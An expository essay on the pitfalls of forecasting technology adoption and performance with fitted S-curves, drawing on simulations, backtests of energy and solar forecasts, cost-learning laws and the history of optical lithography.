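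Logistic curves fitted to early data tend to put the midpoint at the present because early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level, and a logistic curve reaches its midpoint at half its ceiling. Doubling the current level is a reasonable guess for someone who knows only that the ceiling is higher, but the software reports that guess as a result.

Modis describes the same bias in his contribution to the survey *Forecasting* (2020). He writes that the fitted curve flattens "as early and as low" as the procedure allows, whatever program the forecaster uses, and that larger errors in the data make this worse. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and choosing the highest ceiling, as long as there is a good reason for it. This works against the bias, but the ceiling then depends largely on the forecaster's judgement.

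The Bass model has the same problem. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), Van den Bulte and Lilien noted that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of people who have adopted by the last observation. They refitted the model to twelve innovations as more data arrived. Each 10 per cent rise in observed adoption came with a rise of roughly 5 per cent in the estimated ceiling. A forecaster who saw only one of these estimates would not know that later ones would be higher.

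Estimates for real innovations might drift simply because their markets grew, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated data from a Bass model with a fixed ceiling. The estimates still drifted by about the same amount. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the fits could underestimate the size of the market by 20 per cent and overestimate the strength of imitation by 30 per cent. Adding more parameters increased the drift in six innovations where they tried it.

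Better software may help somewhat. Langrené and colleagues cite research in which a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, gave unbiased estimates from sales data that stopped before the peak. Such a method can keep a program from settling on a poor fit when a better one exists, but it can't show which of two ceilings is right if both fit the data equally well.

The tendency to place the bend too close to the present can make a forecast badly wrong. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to predict about 14 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, the actual number was already more than ten times as high. New waves and government decisions also contributed to the error.

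They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound. This works if damping builds up gradually or late, but if damping sets in quickly and then eases, the fitted ceiling may be too high. They also treat the fitted midpoint as a lower bound, but admit that this is of little use because a forecaster learns from it only that the bend may still be to come.

### How low the fitted ceilings are

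Wagenvoort used simulations to measure the bias. He generated data from a logistic curve with a known ceiling and a growth rate k of 0.3, and added random noise of about 10 per cent to the early readings. He then cut off the data at various points and fitted a logistic curve to the 50 yearly readings before each cut-off. He repeated this 10,000 times for each cut-off.

When the data stopped at 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was about 40 per cent of the true one, and the middle half of the fits ranged from 20 to 55 per cent. The median fit put the midpoint seven years ahead instead of the true ten. Forecasts based on these fits stayed close to the true curve until it reached about 20 per cent of its ceiling, then fell below it. Estimates of the growth rate were nearly right throughout.

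The bias shrank as more of the curve became visible, but in the main simulations it lasted until the data covered 30 to 40 per cent of the rise. That threshold isn't universal, and with Gompertz curves the bias was confined to the first 20 per cent. The tendency to place the bend near the present was also weaker than in the simulated epidemic, since a fitted ceiling of 0.4 times the true one was still eight times the level already reached. The strength of this tendency depends on the noise, the number of readings and the fitting method.

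The results above come from a method that matched the way Wagenvoort had generated the noise. He also tried nonlinear least squares, a standard method that minimises the squared gaps between the curve and the data. The median fitted ceiling was then about 0.7 times the true one, which looks better, but the middle half of the fits ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. Errors in the data can raise the estimate much further than they can lower it. If the last few readings happen to be low, they look like the start of a bend, and the program puts the ceiling just above them, but if they happen to be high, the data look purely exponential, and a ceiling five times the true one fits about as well as one fifty times the true one. The average forecast was therefore far too high even though the median was too low.

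Wagenvoort suggests that the bias helps explain Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It could help explain errors in forecasts that come from fitted curves, but many people who underestimate a technology have never fitted a curve, so their mistakes need another explanation.

### Correcting the bias

If a fitting method makes a predictable error, a forecaster can measure the error on artificial data and then remove it. Wagenvoort does this in four steps:

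1. Fit a logistic curve to the real data, and note the growth rate, the amount of noise, and the time between the last reading and the fitted midpoint.
2. Generate many artificial data sets with the same growth rate and noise but a known ceiling. Cut them off at different stages, fit each one in the same way, and record the average ratio of the fitted ceiling to the true one at each stage.
3. Find the stage at which the artificial fits put the midpoint about as far from the last reading as the real fit did.
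4. Divide the real fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage, then estimate the growth rate and midpoint again with the new ceiling.

For example, if the first fit gives a ceiling of 8 per cent and the ratio for that stage is 0.4, the corrected ceiling is 20 per cent. In his tests at the original noise level, the method removed nearly all of the bias in the median. With data up to 5 per cent of the true ceiling, the middle half of the corrected estimates ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true ceiling. This is a large improvement, but the other half still fell outside that range.

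The method requires good estimates of the growth rate and the noise, because the artificial data depend on both. It also requires errors that scale with the size of the market. If the errors have a fixed size, their importance depends on the true ceiling, which the forecaster is trying to find. Doubling the noise weakened the correction considerably, and when the data stopped at 1 to 5 per cent of the ceiling, the median corrected estimate was only 30 to 80 per cent of the true value.

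Real data can be noisier still. Wagenvoort applied the correction to solar power and electric vehicles, and estimated that the noise in solar capacity and in electric vehicles' share of new sales was roughly four to five times the original level. The electric vehicle series also had only 15 annual data points. He presents the resulting projections as demonstrations of the method, and they should be treated only as that.

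Even with little noise, the correction relies on the assumptions that the forecaster knows which kind of S-curve the technology is following and that nothing will interrupt it. It addresses a bias in the fitting, so a forecaster can't use it to learn whether later buyers will behave like the first ones.

### Fixing the ceiling at 100 per cent

Many forecasters fix the ceiling in advance, usually at 100 per cent of the market, instead of estimating it. If that figure is right, they can estimate the growth rate and midpoint with almost no bias, according to Wagenvoort's analysis. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* recommends that forecasters who know the ceiling first extend the early exponential growth and then estimate how far the real curve will lag behind it. This at least makes their assumption about damping explicit.

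But many technologies level off well below 100 per cent of the market. The second technology in the table never gets beyond 20 per cent. A forecaster who set the ceiling at 100 per cent and fitted a Fisher-Pry line to its first four readings would get an excellent fit and predict that the technology would have half the market in year 9.2.

A less extreme error can still shift the date by about two years. Suppose a technology starts at 1 per cent with a k of 0.50. If its ceiling is 100 per cent, it reaches half the market in year 9.2. If its ceiling is 60 per cent, it does so in year 11.4. Setting the ceiling too high therefore makes the date for any given share too early. It also makes the midpoint too late, because the fitted curve's midpoint is at a higher share than the real one. A forecast should name the share it refers to, since "the midpoint" means 50 per cent of the market on one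 curve and 30 per cent on the other.

Leaving the ceiling free tends to produce the opposite error. The fitted ceiling is usually too low, so the forecast puts the slowdown too early and underestimates the later stages of adoption or rules them out. Two forecasters with the same data can therefore disagree about whether a technology will ever reach half its market only because one fixed the ceiling and the other didn't. Publishing the dates for several plausible ceilings would show readers how much the forecast depends on that choice.

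Independent evidence about the ceiling helps a forecast more than a closer fit to early data. For a product that needs a driveway, the number of homes with driveways is a better guide to the ceiling than the first four years of sales. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once adoption passes a third of the ceiling. They would trust it only when the ceiling is estimated independently of the adoption data, since a forecaster who underestimates the ceiling will also conclude too soon that adoption has passed a third of it.

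The right ceiling also depends on what the curve measures. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating total stock, yearly additions and market share as interchangeable. A new kind of car could reach 100 per cent of new sales while most cars on the road are still of the old kind, so a date estimated for one measure does not apply to the other. Performance curves often have no natural maximum. One example is the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which the evaluator METR measures.

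Forecasters can also borrow information from older technologies whose whole curves are known. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, combine the histories of 120 mature technologies to forecast younger ones, giving a range of outcomes instead of a single curve. Backtests can test this approach by using only the data up to a past date and scoring the forecasts against what followed. The approach also assumes that the new technology resembles the old ones. *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* points out that comparable products are hardest to find for genuinely new technologies, where a forecast would be most valuable.

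## How curve-based forecasts have scored

Wagenvoort's simulations measure how far a fit can miss when a technology follows the kind of curve being fitted. A real technology may also depart from that pattern, so forecasters need to know how well fitted curves have predicted later data. Energy is a good test case because its statistics go back to 1860 and some forecasts are old enough to score.

### The world's energy mix after 1979

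*The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. It extended Fisher and Pry's straight line, which handles only two competitors. In the extended model, each source's share rises along one logistic curve, passes through a peak and falls along another. The shares must add up to 100 per cent, so the model calculates those of the rising and falling sources first and assigns the remainder to the source at its peak.

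They fitted about 300 examples, and the fit was consistently good. Worldwide, a new source took about 100 years to go from 1 to 50 per cent of the market, and wars and depressions hardly disturbed the lines. They wrote that it was "as though the system had a schedule, a will, and a clock".

They also backtested the model, using only data from 1900 to 1920 to extend the curves by half a century. The results stayed close to the record. Even the forecast for natural gas, which had 2 per cent of the market in 1920, was only about 7 percentage points off at the end. This is impressive for a period that includes a depression and a world war. But they had worked out the model's rules from cases whose outcomes they already knew, so the test was not completely blind.

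Their forecasts for the next 50 years included a fairly rapid end to coal, a large role for gas and a negligible one for solar power. For West Germany, the curves showed oil virtually disappearing by 2000.

Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, scored an earlier version of the world projection, which Marchetti had published in 1977, against the shares at the end of the century:

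| Source | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | about 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

The shares had almost stopped changing in the mid-1980s. Coal has still not begun its predicted rapid decline. The world burned 0.7 per cent more of it in 2025 than in 2024, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Oil was still Germany's largest source of energy in 2000.

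The nuclear forecast looks better, but only up to 2000. Marchetti and Nakicenovic put nuclear power at 6 per cent of world energy in that year, and Wagenvoort reports a plateau of about 4.5 per cent from around 1995, on a somewhat different measure. In 1979 nuclear power was too new for the two to fit a slope, so they based the 6 per cent on official construction plans. Their curve went on rising after 2000, while the real share stalled and then fell. The solar forecast was right for most of the 50 years, though by 2025 solar panels produced 8.7 per cent of the world's electricity.

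Devezas and colleagues tried to rescue the model by merging oil and gas into a single source and adding energy efficiency as a competitor, measured as the fuel the world would have burned without efficiency gains. With these changes, the logistic pattern seems to continue. Efficiency did matter, since the world produced about 45 per cent more output per unit of energy in 2000 than in 1970. But they chose the new categories after the old ones had failed, and a forecaster in 1979 would have had to know in advance to include efficiency.

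Later users of logistic models reached different conclusions. Modis (2019), in *Forecasting energy needs with logistics*, refitted the substitution model to data since 1965 and expected renewables other than hydropower to overtake nuclear power by the late 2030s. They have already done so in electricity, where wind and solar alone generated almost twice as much as nuclear plants in 2025. Modis (2024) forecast that renewables would supply around 30 per cent of world energy by mid-century, the same share as gas and the same as coal and oil combined. International Futures' *Energy Forecasts* describes a 1996 study by Kwasnicki and Kwasnicka, also based on a logistic model, that forecast a nuclear share of about 30 per cent by 2050. Forecasters using the formula must choose the period and the categories, and those choices can completely change the result.

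### Solar forecasts that levelled off too soon

Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected the energy mix to change faster than it did. By contrast, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, underestimated the growth of solar power. Through the 2000s and much of the 2010s, the main scenarios in its yearly *World Energy Outlook* showed annual solar installations levelling off or growing only slowly. Installations kept rising, so the projections in each new edition started from a higher level and then flattened out again.

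The IEA describes these paths as scenarios that follow from particular government policies, not as predictions, and it did not derive them from fitted logistic curves. Still, many planners read them as forecasts, and errors that repeat in the same direction year after year are hard to attribute to chance. The pattern resembles the fitted midpoint that keeps moving later, but part of the cause is different. A scenario that counts only policies governments have already announced leaves out later ones. According to the IEA, by 2025 solar power had become the first modern renewable source to contribute the largest share of growth in world energy demand.

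The US Energy Information Administration was slow to recognise the decline of American coal power. Skeptical Science compared the agency's yearly forecasts with the outcome. In 2008 the agency expected coal generation to grow, but generation began falling immediately. The agency did not forecast a long-term decline until 2023.

People who distrusted steep curves had good reasons. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, recalled that in 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had only 81.5. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an advocate of renewable energy, expected small-scale renewables to supply 30 per cent of American energy by 2000, and they supplied about a tenth of the amount he forecast. Smil also noted that the price of silicon for solar panels had recently more than doubled, and he rejected the idea that the costs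 of new energy technologies would fall exponentially. His scepticism would have served a forecaster well for nuclear power in 1974, but solar panels became dramatically cheaper in the decade after he wrote.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence

The 300 good fits of 1979 did not ensure that the accompanying forecasts were accurate. Meade and Islam (1998) studied the problem more generally in *Technological Forecasting*. They sorted 29 published growth-curve models into three classes according to when growth begins to slow. They then generated artificial data from known models and tried to identify the true model from how closely each candidate fitted and how stable its results were. The right class was easier to identify than the right model, so they suggested combining the forecasts of several plausible models. These combinations tended to do better than their individual members.

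Wagenvoort's collection of completed technologies shows the same difficulty in real data. Logistic, Gompertz and asymmetric Richards curves all typically explain more than 90 per cent of the variation in a technology's full history. Most histories of successful technologies rise fairly smoothly, so almost any rising curve with a few adjustable constants can fit them. But when he hid the later data, the Gompertz forecasts were far too low.

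### A backtest on 120 technologies

The best evidence for S-curves comes from chapter 4 of Wagenvoort's thesis, which he wrote with François Lafond, J. Doyne Farmer and Joel Dyer. They narrowed 1,362 data series to 120 mature technologies, from canals and twelfth-century monasteries to home internet access, and based the asymmetric Richards curve on them. The curve's shape fits most of these technologies well when the ceiling, speed and starting date are set separately for each.

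The backtest started each forecast at the point when the technology had reached 5 per cent of its eventual ceiling. Sixty-eight technologies had enough data by then. The method combined each technology's early record with the range of growth rates and noise seen across the whole collection to produce a spread of possible futures. The table gives the typical error of the middle forecast as a multiple, so 2.0 means the forecast was twice or half the true level.

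| Level at which the forecast was scored | Asymmetric curve | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ceiling | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The asymmetric curve was more accurate than the logistic at every stage. The thesis describes the asymmetric curve's errors as typically within a factor of two, but the underlying figures imply a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 for all but the nearest target. These are medians, so half of the technologies had larger errors. This is still a respectable result for forecasts that sometimes started at a twentieth of the final level and ran for decades.

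In a second test, Wagenvoort used the method to predict when each technology would reach half of its ceiling, supplying the true ceiling, which a real forecaster would not have. The typical forecast date was about eight years too late with data up to 2.5 per cent of the ceiling, and less than two years too late with data up to 10 per cent. Forecasts for reaching 90 per cent of the ceiling were 12 and 6 years too late, respectively. Even with the correct ceiling, the method still tended to predict the transition too late, partly because it underestimated how fast the technologies were growing.

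Wagenvoort also used the backtest to check whether the method's ranges were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that outcomes fall inside the 90 per cent ranges about 90 per cent of the time. The ranges were too narrow, especially at the top, so he widened them by an amount estimated from the same backtest. For forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 per cent of its ceiling, this cut the largest gap between stated and actual frequencies from about 30 percentage points to 14. The improvement held when he tuned the widening on all but one technology and tested it on the one left out.

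The widened ranges for dates were still too narrow. When forecasts used data only up to 10 per cent of the ceiling, the 90 per cent range for reaching the halfway point contained the true year only 76 per cent of the time. The backtest also benefited from some hindsight, because the shape of the curve came from the complete histories of all 120 technologies.

Wagenvoort then applied the method to solar power, which delivered about 1.9 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) of useful energy in 2024. The median forecast for 2050 is roughly 80 PWh a year, about as much useful energy as the world now consumes from all sources. The 90 per cent range runs from 13 to 470 PWh, and the top of it is about six times the world's present consumption. The method reaches such figures because it uses only the history of solar deployment and does not account for how much energy people will want.

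A range this wide is of little use for sizing a power grid, but it conflicts with other forecasts. The typical figure for solar in 2050 among 1,837 scenarios in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is 7.7 PWh, which is below the bottom of the range. Solar generation grew by 30 per cent in 2025. At that rate it would pass 7.7 PWh around 2030, so the disagreement should be settled before 2050.

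As a check, Wagenvoort also forecast solar from data up to 2010. The outcomes to 2024 all fell in the upper part of the 95 per cent range, with the last one barely inside it. The median forecast was too low, as the IEA's scenarios had been.

### Technologies that never finished their curves

The collection included only series that had passed 80 per cent of their estimated ceiling. This rule gives the backtest a known outcome to score but leaves out technologies that failed early or are still growing. Carbon capture, high-speed rail and lithium-ion batteries were excluded because their data showed no sign of levelling off. Successes are also overrepresented in published statistics, because few people keep collecting figures on products that don't sell.

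Testing forecast ranges only on technologies that survived can make the ranges look much more accurate than they are. Suppose 100 young technologies are growing at similar rates, and 60 later collapse. A researcher who studies the 40 survivors could build ranges that contain the outcome for 36 of them, or 90 per cent. If the ranges miss all 60 failures, they are right for only 36 of the original 100. Someone forecasting a young technology does not yet know whether it will survive.

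Wagenvoort acknowledges this and says his results apply to technologies that follow an S-curve. He repeated the backtest with 34 more technologies that he had removed partly by judgement, and got similar results. But those 34 had already passed the 80 per cent test, so they reveal little about failures.

The study's forecasts came closest to failing on nuclear power. The collection of 120 includes nuclear's share of the world's useful energy, but only up to 2002, and the method cuts off periods of sustained decline. In a separate stress test, Wagenvoort forecast total nuclear generation from data up to 1974, when it had been growing by roughly 30 per cent a year. The median forecast for 2024 was about 11,000 terawatt-hours, more than four times the actual 2,500, though the actual figure was still within the low end of the 95 per cent range. A forecast from 1984, after the Three Mile Island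 accident, did reasonably well because the slowdown was already appearing in the data.

He treats the accidents and the regulation that followed as outside disruptions that a smooth curve cannot predict. This describes the model fairly, but a utility ordering reactors in 1974 still bore the cost of those disruptions. He also notes that such breaks are rare in his collection partly because of how he selected it, so their frequency there is a poor guide to how often they will happen to new technologies.

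### Extending costs instead of adoption

Some forecasters extend the cost of a technology instead of its adoption, which avoids estimating a ceiling on the market. The best-known rule is Wright's law, named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

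C = aX^(−b)

C is the cost of a unit, X is cumulative production, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and it takes about 3.1 doublings to halve it. Halving the cost therefore takes about six years if cumulative production doubles every two years, and nearly sixteen if it doubles every five. To predict a date with Wright's law, a forecaster first needs a forecast of production, and may well take that from an S-curve.

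Farmer and Lafond used time instead of production in their 2016 paper *How predictable is technological progress?*. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year it changes by an average amount μ plus a random shock. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is:

V(τ) = s²(τ + τ²/m)

Here s² is the variance of the yearly changes and m is the number of changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated average rate of decline, and its effect grows with each year of the forecast. The full version, which Wagenvoort also uses, adjusts for correlation between successive shocks.

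If a hypothetical technology's log cost has fallen by an average of 0.10 a year for 20 years, with a standard deviation of 0.10, the median forecast is that its cost will halve in seven years. With a range of two standard deviations on each side, the cost halves after three years at the optimistic edge and after nineteen at the pessimistic edge, a 16-year spread despite two decades of fairly steady progress.

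Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by repeatedly forecasting from past data. Once scaled by the formula, the errors for different technologies and time spans followed nearly the same distribution. A forecaster can therefore estimate how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which is rarely possible with a fitted S-curve. Their data also have a selection problem, since they cover only technologies whose costs somebody recorded for years.

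In a 2021 article, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, Jing Meng and co-authors compared how well such models and experts had forecast the 2019 costs of several energy technologies. The models did better overall. Their ranges contained the actual cost more often, and their medians were closer to it. But both models and experts underestimated progress for almost all of the technologies. The comparison supports using a cost model before asking a panel of experts, though it covers only one outcome year and one industry.

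To predict adoption from a cost forecast, a forecaster must also judge at what price buyers will switch and what besides price might stop them.

### When a curve earns trust

In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) draws on 22 years of practice to set out conditions for using S-curves. He looks for something that multiplies and competes for a limited resource, and for data that already cover a large part of the curve. If the data cover half the curve and each reading is accurate to about 10 per cent, he expects the estimated ceiling to be within 20 per cent of the true one 95 per cent of the time. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later, which is within that margin.

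He adds that a forecast holds only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. This is reasonable if the forecaster lists the exceptions beforehand. Otherwise almost any failure can be excused afterwards by calling its cause, such as a reactor accident, unnatural.

An S-curve forecast also depends on the ceiling staying fixed. Wagenvoort's method failed for the amount of energy from gas and hydropower because total demand kept growing by about 2 per cent a year, which pushed both past their supposed limits. The method gave reasonable results when he forecast their market shares instead. Forecasters should therefore check whether the market is growing before fitting a curve to a total.

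*Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies* (MacRae, 2018) tested four diffusion models on 25 technologies that were losing their markets. It also tested an average of similar past declines and the judgement of 250 British managers. Over short periods, a straight line through the last three data points consistently did as well as or better than all of these methods. Forecasters who want to use an S-curve for the next few years should first check whether it beats that line on their own data.

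## Forecasting when a technology will reach its limit

Forecasters can rarely determine the ceiling on adoption from early data, but they can sometimes calculate a limit on performance from physics. Foster based much of his advice in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* on such calculations.

### Foster's method

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of performance that matters to customers, and plot it against the total research effort so far, in money or person-years.
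2. Estimate the technology's limit from physics and from its basic design. Foster pointed out that sails can turn only so much of the wind's power into motion, which limits the speed of any sailing ship.
3. Compare present performance with the limit, and watch how much improvement each further unit of effort brings.
4. When the limit is near and returns are falling, move research money to a rival technology with more room to improve.

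The date when a technology will reach its limit depends on the pace of research. If a technology is 2,000 person-years of work from its limit, 200 engineers will reach it in ten years and 400 in about five.

The estimate of the limit matters even more. A technology that scores 90 against an estimated limit of 100 appears to have little room left to improve. If the true limit is 200, it has more than half of its potential left, and a company that switches to a rival technology may be giving up the better one.

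### Optical lithography

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical called a resist. Printing finer lines makes chips faster. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) traces how experts repeatedly underestimated how fine the lines could get. Henderson interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry and collected data on every commercial development project from 1962 to 1986.

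The experts had a formula for the limit, the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k₁λ/NA

R is the width of the finest line the machine can focus, and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and k₁ is a constant that depends on the lens, the resist and other factors. In the late 1970s experts put k₁ at about 1 and thought wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be difficult to use.

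A larger lens would also give finer lines, but it leaves less room for error. The image is sharp only within a certain distance of the wafer's surface, called the depth of focus:

D = k₂λ/NA²

Here k₂ is 0.5. Chipmakers wanted D to be three times R. Dividing the second formula by the first gives D/R = k₂/(k₁NA), so a ratio of 3 limits NA to about 0.167. The finest possible line is then 240/0.167 nanometres, or about 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). X-rays and electron beams have much shorter wavelengths, and experts expected one of them to replace light before the end of the 1980s.

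The formulas were right, but the values experts used in them became outdated. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus about equal to R, which allowed an NA of 0.5. Japan's Nikon and Canon made breakthroughs in lens design that few had expected from a mature science. Together these changes lowered the limit to 0.48 microns. Better resists and tighter production control then reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research settings, which brought the limit close to 0.2 microns.

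Henderson notes that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, people could have explained the change afterwards as the inevitable result of the Rayleigh criterion. Her plot of line width against research effort looks like Foster's curve, with rapid early progress and slower, more expensive progress later. She concludes that the pattern is useful for describing a technology's history, but forecasters can't rely on it to predict absolute limits.

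The forecasts kept failing after she wrote. In 1994 experts put the limit of optical lithography at about 0.2 microns, which implied that chipmakers would replace it in their most advanced work within three or four years. Griff Resor describes a later roadmap that put the end of optical lithography six years away and "didn't last long". According to the trade site SemiWiki, the X-ray programmes were based on the assumption that optical methods would stop at 0.25 microns, yet chipmakers were still using them for the 14-nanometre generation of chips. (By then generation names no longer matched the width of any line on the chip.) Volume production with extreme ultraviolet light (wavelength 13.5 nanometres) began only around 2019.

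A company that followed Foster's fourth step in 1978 would have moved its money to X-rays or electron beams. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, which never entered mainstream production.

Some calculated limits do hold, such as the speed limit on propellers. To tell a firm limit from a soft one, a forecaster can list every number in the calculation and ask who could change it. For example, the wavelength of a given light source is fixed, but the threefold depth of focus was only what chipmakers needed at the time.

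### Different limits for different companies

In the first of his two 1992 papers on the limits of the S-curve, Christensen studied the same problem in disk drives. He found that some companies got much more performance than others from the same kinds of component. Progress flattened at different levels for different companies, so they could not all use one curve to decide when to switch. As Henderson summarises his argument, the technology was too complex to forecast accurately, and predictions of a limit tended to be self-fulfilling. A company that believed its components were near their limit spent its research money on something else, and its progress then slowed, which seemed to confirm the prediction.

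The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II*, found that newcomers had an advantage in architectural innovation (new ways of putting components together) but not in the components themselves. A forecaster who tracked only the limits of components could therefore miss the kind of change most dangerous to an established company.

Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, raise the more general objection that the S-curve depends partly on companies' strategy. The usual explanation for the curve is that engineers first explore a technology, with little visible improvement, and then exploit what they have learned, but companies decide when to stop exploring.

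Their example is Better Place and Tesla, which both bet on lithium-ion batteries in the late 2000s. Better Place used existing batteries and built stations where drivers could swap them. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla kept developing the batteries and the process for making them. The companies differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't establish the theory, but it illustrates why a technology's past performance is an unreliable guide to what it could have done.

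### Steps, waits and repeated crossings

Foster's method also needs a fairly smooth curve, because managers have to recognise when returns are falling. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then improve in sharp steps. A manager who mistook a flat period for the end of the curve might abandon a technology just before its next big improvement.

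In Foster's scheme a new technology overtakes the old one once, but Sood and Tellis found that the paths of rival technologies could cross several times or never. Liquid-crystal computer monitors, for instance, first overtook cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996. Cathode-ray monitors then regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model built from this pattern. The model uses the histories of a technology and of others to predict how long its performance will stay flat and how large the next step will be. Sood, James and colleagues tested it on 25 technologies in six markets, from light bulbs to car batteries, with 804 technology-years of data. They hid the last five years of each record and compared the forecasts with what happened. The table gives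 the median error of each method without and with extra information, such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors.

| Method | Error without extra information | Error with extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Step-and-wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The errors are on a logarithmic scale, where 0.20 means that a forecast was off by roughly 20 per cent. Without extra information, all three S-curves did worse than assuming that performance would not improve for five years.

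Part of the step-and-wait model's advantage comes from how Sood and colleagues measured performance. They recorded the best product on sale each year, which changes only when a company launches something better, so their data always moves in steps. But this method doesn't guarantee long waits between steps. The model's average wait was a little over a year for magnetic storage and almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs.

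Five years is also a short test period, and a forecast of no change would do much worse over thirty. The step-and-wait model was the best or joint best for only ten of the 25 technologies. For LED lighting, every method was off by a factor of three or more. Average results across many technologies therefore offer little reassurance to someone forecasting a technology that is about to change quickly.

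### What else the new technology needs

Customers may not switch as soon as a new technology performs better. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (2016), Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor studied ten lithography technologies introduced over 40 years. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that each new technology performed better than the existing one, but that this explained only a small part of how quickly it spread. More depended on complements, the other products users need in order to benefit from a technology. He compared the problem to having a superb new camera when nobody yet makes good enough film for it.

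An earlier article by the two researchers, Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, reports how long each technology took to win the largest share of the market:

| Technology | What else had to change | Years from launch to dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity printing | Very little | 1 |
| Projection scanners | Lenses, masks | 4 |
| G-line steppers (436 nm) | Lenses, resist | 4 |
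| I-line steppers (365 nm) | Lenses, some changes to resist | 6 |
| Deep ultraviolet (248 nm) | Light source, lenses, masks, resist | 12 |
| X-ray | Light source, masks | Never |

The need for a new kind of resist delayed the 248-nanometre machines. Their sales took off as the number of conference papers about resist development began to fall, a sign that engineers had solved the main problems. Forecasters could look for a similar sign in other technologies, though the evidence comes from a single case.

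A technology can demonstrate a capability decades before manufacturers adopt it for mass production. According to the engineer Fabian Pease, researchers used electron beams to make lines narrower than 100 nanometres in 1960 and a 10-nanometre feature three years later. The machines were too slow for mass production, and by the 1990s chipmakers were still printing much wider lines with light. Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. But I-line steppers replaced G-line steppers even though their wavelength was only about a sixth shorter. His rule may hold for technologies that need new complements, but it is too strict for those that fit easily into existing production.

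Better complements can also prolong the life of the old technology. New lenses and resists improved optical lithography while the makers of X-ray machines were still struggling with masks. The first X-ray machines were meant to print lines of 1 to 1.5 microns, but optical lithography kept improving during the delays, and by 1994 X-ray machines had to print lines of about 0.1 microns to compete. Henderson cites earlier research that found the same pattern in iceboxes, steam locomotives and gas lighting, all of which improved markedly after a new rival appeared.

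Adner and Kapoor therefore consider the old and new technologies together. They expect replacement to be fastest when the new technology needs no new complements and the old one has little room to improve, and slowest when both conditions are reversed. If the new technology still lacks complements and the old one has little room to improve, the old one can keep its market for years and then lose it quickly. If the new technology has the complements it needs but the old one is still improving, the two may share the market for a long time.

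This framework explains why lithography forecasts often expected new tools too soon. Kapoor said that industry roadmaps typically predicted that new tools would reach the mainstream in three to five years, but that they often took twice as long or never reached it. He also said that he and his colleagues could not yet forecast technologies as well as they would like. Their evidence comes from one industry with a small number of expert customers, and forecasters still have to estimate when the missing complements will be ready.

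### Stacked S-curves

People who expect progress to continue have a good reply to most claims that a technology is near its limit. Even if the claim is correct, another technology may take over, as Kurzweil argued for computing, so calculating the limit of one approach doesn't establish the limit of the whole field. In lithography, for example, chipmakers moved from contact printers to scanners and steppers and then to lasers, while the lines they printed kept getting finer.

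The weakness of stacked S-curves is that nothing in them dates the next technology. Suppose that each technology's ceiling is r times the previous one, and that a new technology arrives every T years. The long-run growth rate of the whole stack is then:

g = ln r / T

If each technology's performance ceiling is ten times the previous one's and a new technology arrives every ten years, performance grows by about 26 per cent a year. If a new technology arrives every twenty years, growth falls to about 12 per cent. A forecaster who extends the overall trend assumes that new technologies will keep arriving as often and offering gains as large as before.

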